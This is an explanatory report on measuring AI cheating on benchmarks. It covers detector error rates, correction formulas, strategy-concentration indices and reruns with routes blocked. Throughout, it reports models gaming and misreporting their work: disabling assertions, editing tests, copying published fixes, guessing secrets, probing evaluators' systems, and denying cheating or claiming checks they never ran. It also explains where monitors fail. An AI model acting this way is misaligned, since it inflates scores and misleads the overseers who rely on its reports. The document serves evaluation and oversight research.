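Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three successes in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online and one in which o3 had. o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by fitting its code to the tests, and CAISI found no such cases for the other four models. In one of the five, an assertion failed because the data contained overlapping entries. The task description suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the assertion.

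Models attempted exploits far more often than they succeeded. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess a secret string on at least one task, some of them in most of their runs, and no guess was ever right. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the test files, which the scorer restores before marking. On CVE-Bench, several models changed their local copy of the target's source code, which had no effect on the server they were supposed to attack.

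Only successful exploits inflate a score, so Terminal-Bench's maintainers decided to run their model judge over the passing runs in each submission and give zero to any that used an exploit. Failed attempts are still worth recording because a change to the scorer could make them succeed. For example, if SWE-bench Verified stopped restoring its test files, some edits to those files that now have no effect would earn credit.

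The result also depends on how cases are counted. The five cases of test fitting make up 1% of o4-mini's runs but 0.2% of the runs by all five models, and Hamin and Edelman's summary gives the 0.2%. Someone deciding whether to trust o4-mini's score needs the 1%. Counting actions instead of runs can make a problem look more widespread than it is. When UK AISI reviewed 122 runs in the summer of 2026, it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. They came from 10 runs, and most were part of a single line of activity by one agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

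### The UK study of five leading models

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often five models attempted to cheat on hacking tasks. The tasks require models to break into simulated systems while staying within a stated scope and following a set of rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope or broke a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI used another model to monitor each run, including the tested model's reasoning where available, and revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives.

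AISI published the rates in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
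| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, these rates would have standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Chance could then easily explain the differences among the three GPT models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. Repeated runs of the same tasks would make the real errors larger. AISI saw no clear relationship between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. Five models from two developers are too few to establish either claim.

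The rates count attempts, so they can't be compared with CAISI's rates of successful cheating. AISI calls them lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In the most striking case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Transcript review can therefore also help evaluators find broken items.

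AISI also says that people review the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model's cheating went uncaught in the results it reports. This is stronger assurance than most published scores come with, but it depends on how many exploits the reviewers miss, and they can't report exploits they didn't notice. Detection can also affect the result of a whole evaluation. METR (2026), a research organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

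### How often a detector is right

The whole review process, including its rubric, models and threshold, is a detector. Its true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of exploit runs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest runs it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that used an exploit.

Suppose 5% of a system's 1,000 successful runs used an exploit, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The detector flags 40 of the 50 exploit runs and misses the other 10. It also flags about 28 honest runs, so its precision is about 58%. If the evaluator gave zero to every flagged run without checking, those honest runs would lose their credit. Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge its judge's findings, which helps correct this kind of error.

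Precision also depends on how common exploits are. The same detector gives very different results when only that share changes:

| Runs that used an exploit | True flags per 1,000 runs | False flags per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 30 | 5% |
| 1% | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| 5% | 40 | 28 | 58% |
| 67% | 536 | 10 | 98% |

Published audits cover this whole range. The first row matches CAISI's pooled rate of test fitting on SWE-bench Verified. The last matches Frontier Science, where Shao and colleagues found that 331 of 494 passing runs had benefited from a flaw in the benchmark, usually a reachable source of answers. They found no cases in other groups of runs. Precision measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. The true-positive and false-positive rates carry over better, but still imperfectly, because exploits may be easier to spot on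 some benchmarks than on others.

### Estimating the true rate of exploits

The share of runs that a detector flags is not the share that used an exploit. In the example it flags about 6.85% of the runs, while the true rate is 5%. If π is the true rate, the flags consist of exploits that the detector caught and honest runs that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = true-positive rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

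Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (6.85 − 3)/(80 − 3), or 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Both error rates are uncertain because the evaluator has to estimate them from runs that people have labelled. Suppose the detector flags 40 of 50 labelled exploit runs and 6 of 200 labelled honest runs. The corrected rate is still 5%, but its standard error is about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 8.6%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Labelling 2,000 honest runs would narrow the interval to about 2.7% to 7.3%, while labelling more exploit runs would hardly change it. When exploits are rare, evaluators should therefore devote much of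 their labelling effort to honest runs.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the study resampled both the reviewed papers and the error rates 10,000 times, applying the formula each time, so the interval includes uncertainty in the labels as well as in the main data. This method assumes that the error rates stay constant across all 65,704 pairs, which is harder to defend when an evaluator compares AI systems that use different exploits.

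The formula fails when the detector is poor. Its denominator is the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. With rates of 10% and 8%, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would move the estimate by 50 points. The formula can also give a negative estimate if the flag rate is below the false-positive rate. It is then sensible to conclude that the true exploit rate may be zero, and to give an interval that shows how high it could be.

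With the corrected rate, the evaluator knows that about 50 of the 1,000 successes used an exploit, but not which ones. A person still has to read the flagged runs to find the 40 that did.

### When a review finds no exploits

If people check 100 randomly chosen runs without error and find no exploits, the true exploit rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate 100 runs would contain no exploits about 5% of the time. For a larger sample of n runs with no exploits, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 runs with no exploits.

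The limit is higher when reviewers miss some exploits. If they find none in a sample of 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7% if they catch 80% of exploits, or about 15% if they catch only 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judge had recall close to 20% when it reviewed agents that handle customer transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no failures. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero can't limit the true rate unless independent human labels show how much the judge misses.

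The same calculation applies to the unflagged runs in the earlier example, where 10 of about 932 used an exploit. A person who reads 100 of these runs has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and reading about 240 raises that chance to 95%. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for such samples as an open question, but an evaluator who has decided how many missed exploits would matter can use this calculation to choose a starting size.

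These limits hold only if the runs are independent, but on CVE-Bench, several models CAISI tested used the same loopholes in the same few tasks. A hundred runs spread over ten tasks may miss a loophole that affects an eleventh, so a sample should cover as many tasks as possible.

### How accurate are current detectors?

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test for exploit detectors. It contains 517 transcripts of programming sessions, 249 of them honest and 268 with at least one of 54 types of exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, and three software engineers reviewed them for realism and for the presence of an exploit. About 81% passed.

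The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. The paper defines this rate as a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 for exploit runs with the F1 for honest runs. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. The paper also describes the 63% as the share of exploits caught, which does not match its definition.

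Macro F1 can be very different from the share of exploits a detector catches. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, a detector that never raised a false alarm would have a macro F1 of 45% if it caught about 12% of the exploits, and 63% if it caught about 35%. A detector with more false alarms could get the same scores while catching more exploits. Tossing a coin for each transcript would give a macro F1 of about 50%. An evaluator therefore can't use TRACE's 63% as the true-positive rate in the correction formula, and papers that test detectors should publish both false-positive and false-negative rates.

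For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 read one transcript at a time, every run it flagged contained an exploit, but it missed most of the exploits. Its flags would therefore be good evidence that a run contained an exploit, but the lack of a flag would be very weak evidence that a run was clean. When it read ten transcripts together, its Detection Rate rose by 34 points, the largest gain of any model.

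Detectors were fairly good at naming exploits that tampered with tests, where the evidence is in the code. They did much worse when they had to understand the purpose of the work, as with misused tools or leaked information. The human reviewers handled both kinds well, which is a strong reason to keep people in the process.

Using several models as reviewers helps less than it might seem. The three best detectors on TRACE agreed on 90.9% of their verdicts. If three models miss the same exploits, averaging their scores won't recover them, so a panel like CAISI's mainly smooths out the occasional mistakes of a single model. (A method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is also called TRACE, but it detects exploits by measuring how much reasoning effort an answer took.)

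### Known exploits and new ones

METR (2025) reports a more favourable result on MALT, its set of 10,919 labelled transcripts. On the human-reviewed runs, the best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad behaviour at a false-positive rate of 5%. But METR had found only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. Many of the other examples came from models that METR had told to misbehave, often in obvious ways. METR says that strong results on MALT are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

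Detectors usually perform better on known exploits than on new ones because of how evaluators collect the examples. METR found its natural cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, followed by manual review. An exploit that all these methods missed isn't in the set, so it can't lower a monitor's measured true-positive rate. AISI had a similar problem when it tested its monitor on cases that people had already identified. The rubric adds to the problem because its examples come from the same known cases.

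Suppose a detector catches 80% of familiar exploits and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If a new system's exploits are half familiar and half unfamiliar, the detector's true-positive rate is 50%. With exploits in 5% of runs and a false-positive rate of 3%, it flags 5.35% of runs. An evaluator who corrects for detector errors but still assumes an 80% true-positive rate would estimate that exploits occur in about 3.1% of runs, which is about two fifths too low.

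One way to estimate the loss is to remove one type of exploit from the rubric and any tuning examples, then measure how often the detector still catches it. Repeating this for each type gives a better idea of how the detector would perform on new types. The estimate may still be too optimistic, because someone had already found every type in the test.

A detector can also succeed by recognizing how its test set was made. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding faults in agents, including faults in their set-up before a run. On one of six sources of set-ups, a rule that looked only at the order in which things were declared got a perfect score by using a regularity in the data, without checking for faults. Transcripts that a model wrote on request, like those in Deshpande and colleagues' test, could contain similar regularities, so a detector's accuracy on them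 needs to be confirmed on real runs.

### Exploits that appear only across transcripts

A reviewer who reads runs one at a time can miss evidence that is spread over many of them. For example, an agent that opens a file of notes and follows them looks diligent. If the notes contain the exact answers to several tasks, the reviewer needs to find out where they came from, but may not think to do so until similar files keep turning up.

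*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system that searches for such patterns. It groups similar transcripts and directs an agent to compare the groups and look more closely at suspicious ones. Stein and colleagues ran it on 364 transcripts from the top submission to Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had a reported score of 81.8%. The harness had given the model files named AGENTS.md, and on two tasks these clearly contained the exact answers. When they replaced the results of every run that mentioned AGENTS.md with those of the next-best submission using the same model, the score fell to 71.7% and the submission dropped to 14th place.

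That ten-point fall is an estimate of how much the file could have mattered, since they confirmed exact answers on only two tasks. Stein and colleagues call it cheating by the developer, but Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that the agent downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the file. The maintainers gave those runs zero, their penalty for reward hacking by a model. They left the submission on the leaderboard, although their policy is to remove submissions whose developers cheated.

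Meerkat also found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking on Cybench as earlier audits. This supports treating CAISI's counts as lower bounds. However, the new cases came from different collections of runs, so they may not show that CAISI's reviewers missed three quarters of the reward hacking in their own runs.

The clearest evidence that some failures are invisible in single transcripts comes from Stein and colleagues' tests of a different problem, in which a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across separate conversations. With many harmless transcripts mixed in, a monitor that read each transcript alone was almost useless on the biology cases. Meerkat did better but still performed poorly, with an average precision of 0.142 on a scale from 0 to 1. For reward hacking on programming tasks, Meerkat's improvement over single-transcript monitors was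 smaller because those monitors already worked fairly well. Deshpande and colleagues also got better results by reading transcripts in groups, so comparing runs seems worthwhile even when each exploit is visible in its own transcript.

### Why a system's own account is weak evidence

It is easy to ask a system whether it cheated, but the answer isn't reliable. AISI asked the models it tested about their conduct and found that they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat. The models described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged the action, it often said that the rules allowed it. AISI notes that this could be a genuine misunderstanding, so a model may mislead an evaluator without lying.

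A model's admission that it used an exploit is a useful lead, but a denial is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose 5% of runs used an exploit, and the model admits to half of these and never confesses falsely. If it denies using an exploit in a given run, there is still about a 2.6% chance that it used one.

A model's written reasoning has similar limits. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's data, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, because the model determines when it reasons in writing. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign that the action was unauthorized. In other cases, the reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

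Models also claim to have done work they didn't do. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined 30 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on school mathematics problems. In two runs the model used a tool to recheck its answer, and in three others it only said it had rechecked. The numbers are small, but a reviewer who accepted every such statement would have counted five checks instead of two.

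Such statements can also mislead reviewing models. Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors often cleared a run because the agent had been open about its actions, or because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. A rubric can counter this by requiring the reviewer to cite the commands, file changes and tool results that support its verdict. This evidence is usually enough to detect reward hacking. METR found that giving monitors the model's written reasoning made little difference to detection, probably because an exploit has to appear in the agent's code or commands to have any effect.

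## Measuring how far the score depends on one strategy

A review of transcripts can show that some successes used an exploit. The importance of those successes depends on how many others used the same strategy. To measure this, an evaluator groups the successful runs by strategy and calculates how unevenly they are distributed.

### Sorting runs into strategies

Sorting by hand is the best place to start. One person reads a sample of successful runs and writes a definition of each strategy. A second person then sorts the same runs using only the definitions. Frequent disagreement usually means that a definition is unclear.

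Each run needs exactly one label, or the shares will add up to more than 100%. Choosing one can be hard because systems combine strategies. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to earn high scores under simulated regulations and recorded the loopholes they found. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten rule changes that close known loopholes in that case. For benchmark runs, a workable rule is to label each success by the step that produced the credited result. Under this rule, an agent that tries to repair a bug, gets stuck and downloads the published fix is labelled as having succeeded by copying.

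People also disagree about when two strategies are the same. Liu and colleagues showed two annotators 100 pairs, each made up of a model's strategy and a rule change, and asked whether both concerned the same loophole. They told the annotators to compare mechanisms and ignore wording. The annotators agreed on 83 pairs, and would have agreed on about 50 if they had guessed by tossing coins. A third person settled the other 17, and a model judge then matched the final labels on 93 pairs.

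A model with a rubric can therefore do much of the sorting, but the shares depend on what the rubric counts. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) applies several rubrics to coding agents' runs to measure, for example, how much of the work was editing and how much testing used the project's own test suite. One rubric counts only genuine tool failures, and its total is much lower than the harness's error count for the same runs.

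Clustering software groups similar runs without predefined categories. Liu and colleagues used a simple version to remove near-duplicates before counting new loopholes. An embedding model turned each strategy's text into a list of numbers, and they dropped any strategy whose cosine similarity to one they had already accepted was above 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

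The result of such a procedure can depend on the order of the runs. Suppose strategies A and B have a similarity of 0.92, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.85. If the procedure starts with A, it drops B and keeps C, leaving two strategies. If it starts with B, it drops A and C, leaving one.

Dropping near-duplicates works for counting distinct loopholes, but it discards how often each one occurred. To measure concentration, the evaluator has to add each near-duplicate to its group instead. Wording is also an imperfect guide to conduct. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of their simulations, adding rules to close the loopholes the model had used. Some later outputs kept the same mechanism but sounded more compliant with the new rules, so a clustering method might count them as new strategies.

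Comparing actions avoids part of this problem. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) merged the passing runs on each SWE-bench Verified task into a branching diagram. Runs share a path while their actions are equivalent, even if their search commands differ, and separate when their actions diverge. Each complete path is one known way to solve the task. The method needs several passing runs per task, so it works least well on tasks that systems rarely solve. Sahoo and colleagues required five passing runs, and 47 of their 60 tasks had enough.

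### Calculating concentration

Suppose a system attempts 200 bug-fixing tasks and passes 100. Of those 100, it passed 70 by copying a published fix, 10 by reproducing the bug and then repairing it, 10 by repairing the code after only reading it, 5 by adapting an earlier fix from the same project, and 5 by hard-coding the values the tests expect.

The largest share is 70%. This number is easy to explain, but it ignores how the other 30 successes are divided. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which comes from economics, includes every share. It is the sum of the squared shares:

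HHI = 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.515

The index is the chance that two successes picked at random, with replacement, used the same strategy. It is 1 when one strategy accounts for every success and 0.2 when five strategies are equally common. Economists often compute it from percentages instead of fractions, which would give 5,150 here.

The inverse, 1/HHI, often called the effective number, is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same HHI. In this example it is 1.9, although the system used five strategies.

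Another effective number comes from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the strategy of a random success is. If p is each strategy's share, the formula is

exp(−Σ p ln p)

which gives exp(1.01), or 2.7. It is higher than 1.9 because squaring makes small shares almost disappear, while entropy gives them more weight. If one of the strategies with 5 successes turned out to be five different strategies with one success each, the inverse HHI would stay at 1.9 but the entropy-based number would rise to 3.0. The inverse HHI is therefore the better guide to dependence on the leading strategy. The entropy-based number is more useful for judging how many alternatives the system has shown.

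All these measures have sampling error. If the 100 successes are independent, the 95% interval for the largest share runs from about 61% to 79%. The interval for the HHI runs from about 0.40 to 0.63, or 1.6 to 2.5 effective strategies. Labelling errors add uncertainty, as do the detector errors described earlier.

The HHI is also too high on average in small samples. With only 10 successes it can't fall below 0.1, however varied the system's strategies are. Drawing the two successes without putting the first back corrects this. If n is the number of successes for each strategy and N is the total, the corrected index is

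Σ n(n−1) / (N(N−1))

The correction is negligible for the 100 successes above, lowering the index from 0.515 to 0.510. For 10 successes split 7, 1, 1 and 1, it lowers the index from 0.52 to 0.47.

### How finely to sort

The same 100 successes can look concentrated or varied, depending on how finely the evaluator sorts them. Suppose 35 of the 70 copied fixes came from a newer version of the software package, 20 from the project's online code repository and 15 from discussion forums.

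| Sorting | Categories | Largest share | HHI | Inverse HHI | Entropy-based number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or not copied | 2 | 70% | 0.58 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| The five strategies | 5 | 70% | 0.515 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Copying divided by source | 7 | 35% | 0.21 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Every run in its own category | 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

Every row is correct, so the evaluator has to choose the level that fits the decision. If the evaluator plans to cut off internet access, all three sources of copied fixes belong in one category because the same change would block them all. If the plan is only to block newer versions of the package, the evaluator needs to know that this would affect only 35 of the 70 successes that used copied fixes.

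An evaluator can make the index low by splitting the leading strategy into enough categories. Evaluators should therefore fix their definitions of each strategy before calculating the index, and publish them with it. Reporting the result at two levels of detail also helps, since a conclusion that holds at both is less likely to result from the choice of categories.

### Why a high index is not a fault in itself

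The correct method may also dominate. Suppose one system achieved 95 of its 100 successes by finding and repairing the faulty code and 5 by adapting earlier fixes. Its HHI is about 0.91. Another system used ten different exploits for 10 successes each, so its HHI is only 0.1. The second system looks much better on this measure, even though all of its successes came from exploits.

For this reason, an evaluator should label each strategy as legitimate or an exploit and report the exploits' total share next to the index. That share is 0% for the first of these systems and 100% for the second. In the five-strategy example it is 75%, because copying and fitting the code to the tests are both exploits.

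Even when an agent's dominant strategy is legitimate, relying on it can make a score less informative about other work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents apply a fixed strategy whatever the task demands, and suggested that current designs lack a way to assess a task's complexity and adjust. If a benchmark's tasks all suit that strategy, the score could overstate how well the agent would do elsewhere. The benchmark then needs a wider range of tasks, since there is no exploit to remove.

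### Successes and attempts

Shares among successes show where the score came from. Shares among all attempts show what the system tends to do. The two can differ a lot, as in this fuller version of the example:

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a published fix | 80 | 70 | 88% |
| Reproducing the bug, then repairing it | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Repairing the code after only reading it | 40 | 10 | 25% |
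| Adapting an earlier fix | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Fitting the code to the tests | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Copying accounts for 70% of the successes but only 40% of the attempts. The HHI among attempts is about 0.30, which corresponds to 3.4 effective strategies, compared with 1.9 effective strategies among successes. The system tries several strategies, but most of its successes come from copying. A strategy can also have a smaller share of successes than of attempts. In CAISI's Cybench transcripts, guessing the secret string accounted for some of the attempts but none of the successes.

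The success rates in the table don't prove that copying works better on any given task. The system may copy mainly when the bug is well known, and such bugs may be easier to fix anyway. *Beyond Resolution Rates* describes a similar problem with the length of runs. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but harder tasks produced longer runs whether or not the agent solved them. The paper therefore also compared successes with failures on the same task. Strategies need to be compared on the same task too.

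The largest share also doesn't measure how many points the system would lose without its main strategy. In the example, the 70 copied fixes contribute 35 points to the score of 50%. Without copying, the score could fall to 15% if the system can't solve any of those tasks another way, or stay near 50% if it can solve them all. To find out which is closer, evaluators would have to rerun the tasks with copying blocked.

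### One system and many systems

An HHI calculated from several systems' pooled successes can hide how concentrated each system's successes are. Suppose three systems have 100 successes each, and each relies entirely on a different strategy. The pooled HHI is 0.33, but each system's own HHI is 1. If each system instead divided its successes evenly among the same three strategies, the pooled HHI and each system's own HHI would all be 0.33. An evaluator should therefore report the HHI for each system as well as the pooled one.

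Pooled shares also depend on which systems contributed the most runs. NIST warns that CAISI's study of old transcripts used data collected for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts may differ between benchmarks. Giving each system equal weight removes the effect of unequal run counts, but it doesn't correct for differences in which models were tested.

When a single system relies on an exploit, the cause is probably its training or its own harness. If many systems from different developers rely on the same exploit, it makes sense to look first at what they share, such as the benchmark or a common harness.

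*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harness whose prompts contained full solutions to 107 of 307 problems, which affected all 12 models run through it. The study does not name the harness, but it appears to be *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, which uses problems from the USA Computing Olympiad and has 12 entries on HAL, a Princeton University leaderboard for AI agents. Those entries cover nine models, three of them at two settings each, so they are not 12 independent cases.

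The prompt exposed solutions to 107 problems, 35% of the benchmark, but the models might have solved some of those problems anyway. The scores limit how much the leak could have mattered. For example, a model that solved 210 of the 307 problems must have solved at least 10 of the exposed ones, because only 200 had no solution in the prompt. At most, it solved all 107, which would be 51% of its successes.

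Since every model received the same help, the leak probably distorted comparisons with systems in other harnesses more than comparisons among the 12 entries. It still made comparisons among the entries less informative, because only 200 problems tested what the models could do without being given the solution.

In the study's other case, the Terminal-Bench submission with the AGENTS.md files fell from first place to fourteenth after correction. Only this submission had that help, so removing it changed the ranking.

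A fault in a harness can affect every task. Terminal-Bench reports that an agent called Pilot uploaded each task's folder of tests during set-up. Pilot's developer called this an accident, and the maintainers removed the submission and invited the developer to resubmit. Every success might then have benefited from the uploaded files, and an evaluator would need the transcripts to find out how many did.

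### Published strategy shares

Few evaluations appear to sort all their successes by strategy, although nobody seems to have surveyed this. Audits more often count selected exploits and leave the honest successes as one group. For example, Terminal-Bench's maintainers say the most frequent loophole is finding solutions on the internet, but they don't give its share.

A reader can still calculate limits on the HHI from a single published share. If the leading strategy's share, p, is at least one half, the HHI lies between p² and p² + (1 − p)². It approaches the lower limit when the remaining successes are spread over very many strategies, and reaches the upper limit when they all belong to one. If the 331 of 494 passing runs that Shao and colleagues identified on Frontier Science counted as one strategy, the HHI would be between 0.45 and 0.56, or about 1.8 to 2.2 effective strategies. If those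 331 runs covered several kinds of flaw, the HHI could be much lower.

Sahoo and colleagues classified 1,136 passing runs from eight models by the quality of the work rather than by strategy. They rated 20.2% as "Ideal", 69.1% as "Solid" and 10.7% as "Lucky". A Lucky pass reached a working fix through a poor process, such as repeated blind retries or a failure to check the result. The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% among the models, and ranking the models by quality instead of pass rate moved some by as many as five places.

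The HHI of these three ratings is 0.53, almost the same as in the five-strategy example. But "Solid" covers many different ways of fixing a bug, so this figure doesn't show that the models depend on a single strategy. The formula works on any set of categories, so what the result measures depends on how the categories are defined.

The ratings also detect exploits poorly. About 65% of the quality score depends on how closely a run resembles other passing runs on the same task. If most of those runs copied a published fix, copying would tend to raise the rating. A Lucky pass may also be an honest repair that took many attempts.

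### Strategy collapse during training

Training can reduce the number of strategies a model uses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, accuracy sometimes rises for a while and then drops abruptly. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) attributes these drops to the model concentrating on one strategy.

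They define a strategy by how runs interact during training. Two runs are neighbours if reinforcing one also makes the other more likely, and both respond in nearly the same way when training reinforces any other run in the sample. Runs belong to the same strategy only if they have exactly the same neighbours. This keeps the groups consistent even when run A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C differ. A tolerance, ε, controls how finely runs are grouped. At ε = 0.05, the groups broadly matched the solution methods that another language model identified in correct answers to MATH-500 problems.

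A strategy is dominant when the model uses it on a problem with probability at least 1 − ζ, for some small ζ. If ζ is 0.05, the model uses that strategy in at least 95% of its runs. Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that three common training algorithms tend to produce a dominant strategy, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length. They also argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to maintain its accuracy. If both results hold, continued training will usually end in a collapse.

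Tracking these probabilities during training is impractical, so they propose a substitute, the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

MEI = ‖v₁ + v₂ + … + v_G‖² / (‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²)

G is the number of runs on a problem (16 in the experiments). Each v is a list of numbers describing how the model's output scores would have to change to make one of those runs more likely. The MEI is about 1 when these lists are unrelated and equals G when they are identical.

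The MEI is closely related to the HHI. It would be exactly G times the HHI if all runs in a strategy had identical lists, all lists were the same length, and lists from different strategies were unrelated. It would then reach 16 when one strategy accounted for every run. Huang and colleagues set their alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level for two models before training. The alarm therefore goes off when runs begin to resemble each other, long before the MEI is high enough to show that one strategy dominates.

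In their experiments, the MEI crossed this level early in training, well before accuracy fell. But the argument for a minimum number of strategies assumes that different problems have different answers. This assumption fails on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, so a model can concentrate on one strategy there without its accuracy collapsing. The index also can't show whether the dominant strategy is the correct method or an exploit, because either would make the runs more alike.

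Keeping several strategies in use seemed to help. Huang and colleagues gave each model different methods to try on each training problem and penalized uneven progress among them. Trained this way, a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary training method. The difference is only four problems, but the new method also scored highest in the other seven comparisons in the main experiment, which covered two models and four benchmarks.

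They also report strategy shares for one problem. After the new training, the model used one method in three of ten runs and another in the other seven, which gives an HHI of 0.58 and about 1.7 effective strategies. Ten runs on one problem are too few to describe the model as a whole, but the same calculation works on a larger set. Evaluators outside the developer usually can't calculate the MEI because they lack access to the model's internal values. They can instead compare the HHI of successive versions of a system, using the same tasks and definitions each time.

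## Changing the task to see whether the score survives

An evaluator can measure how many points a system would lose without a suspected strategy by changing the task so that the strategy stops working but the intended skill still works, then comparing scores before and after the change on the same items or closely matched ones. If nothing else about the task changed, any drop larger than chance would produce comes from losing the strategy.

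Correlations are weaker evidence because items that allow an exploit usually differ from the rest in other ways too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that incorrect patches could pass the tests for 28.5% of a 49-task sample from SWE-bench Verified. Across 134 submissions, systems passed these weakly tested tasks 14.14 percentage points more often than well-tested ones that people had rated equally hard. Systems may have exploited the weak tests, but weak tests also pass honest attempts that contain mistakes, and those tasks may have been easier in ways the ratings missed. Rescoring the same patches with stronger tests would remove difficulty as an explanation, because the tasks would not change.

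### Blocking a route and rerunning

In the five-strategy example, a system passed 100 of 200 tasks, 70 of them by copying a published fix. If the evaluator blocks access to published fixes and reruns all 200 tasks, the system might solve 20 of those 70 by itself and pass the other 30 as before. Its score would fall from 50% to 25%. With 50 tasks lost and none gained, the standard error of the drop is about 3.1 points by the paired formula. Some results change between runs even when the tasks stay the same, so the evaluator should also rerun the unmodified tasks to see how many.

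Cursor, a company that makes coding software, ran a test like this on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that a reviewing model read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the projects' commit histories and blocked the internet, except for approved sites for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

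About 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points had come from retrieved fixes, but blocking the internet lowered its score by only 14 points. If the model still passed its other tasks, it must have passed about three quarters of the tasks it had copied. It may have solved these itself or remembered some of the fixes from training, which blocking the internet can't prevent.

The restrictions also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting, including these four:

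| Model and setting | Standard score | Restricted score | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st, 1st |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th, 18th |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10th, 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th, 8th |

Removing internet access also removes documentation, so part of a drop in score may come from missing tools. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks, which suggests that the restrictions do little harm to ordinary work. This control is imperfect because a newer model might use documentation more. A better control is to apply the same restrictions to tasks with no published fix, such as bugs in private projects. If a system lost 3 points on those tasks and 14 on the public ones, about 11 points of the public drop would be due to losing access to the published fixes.

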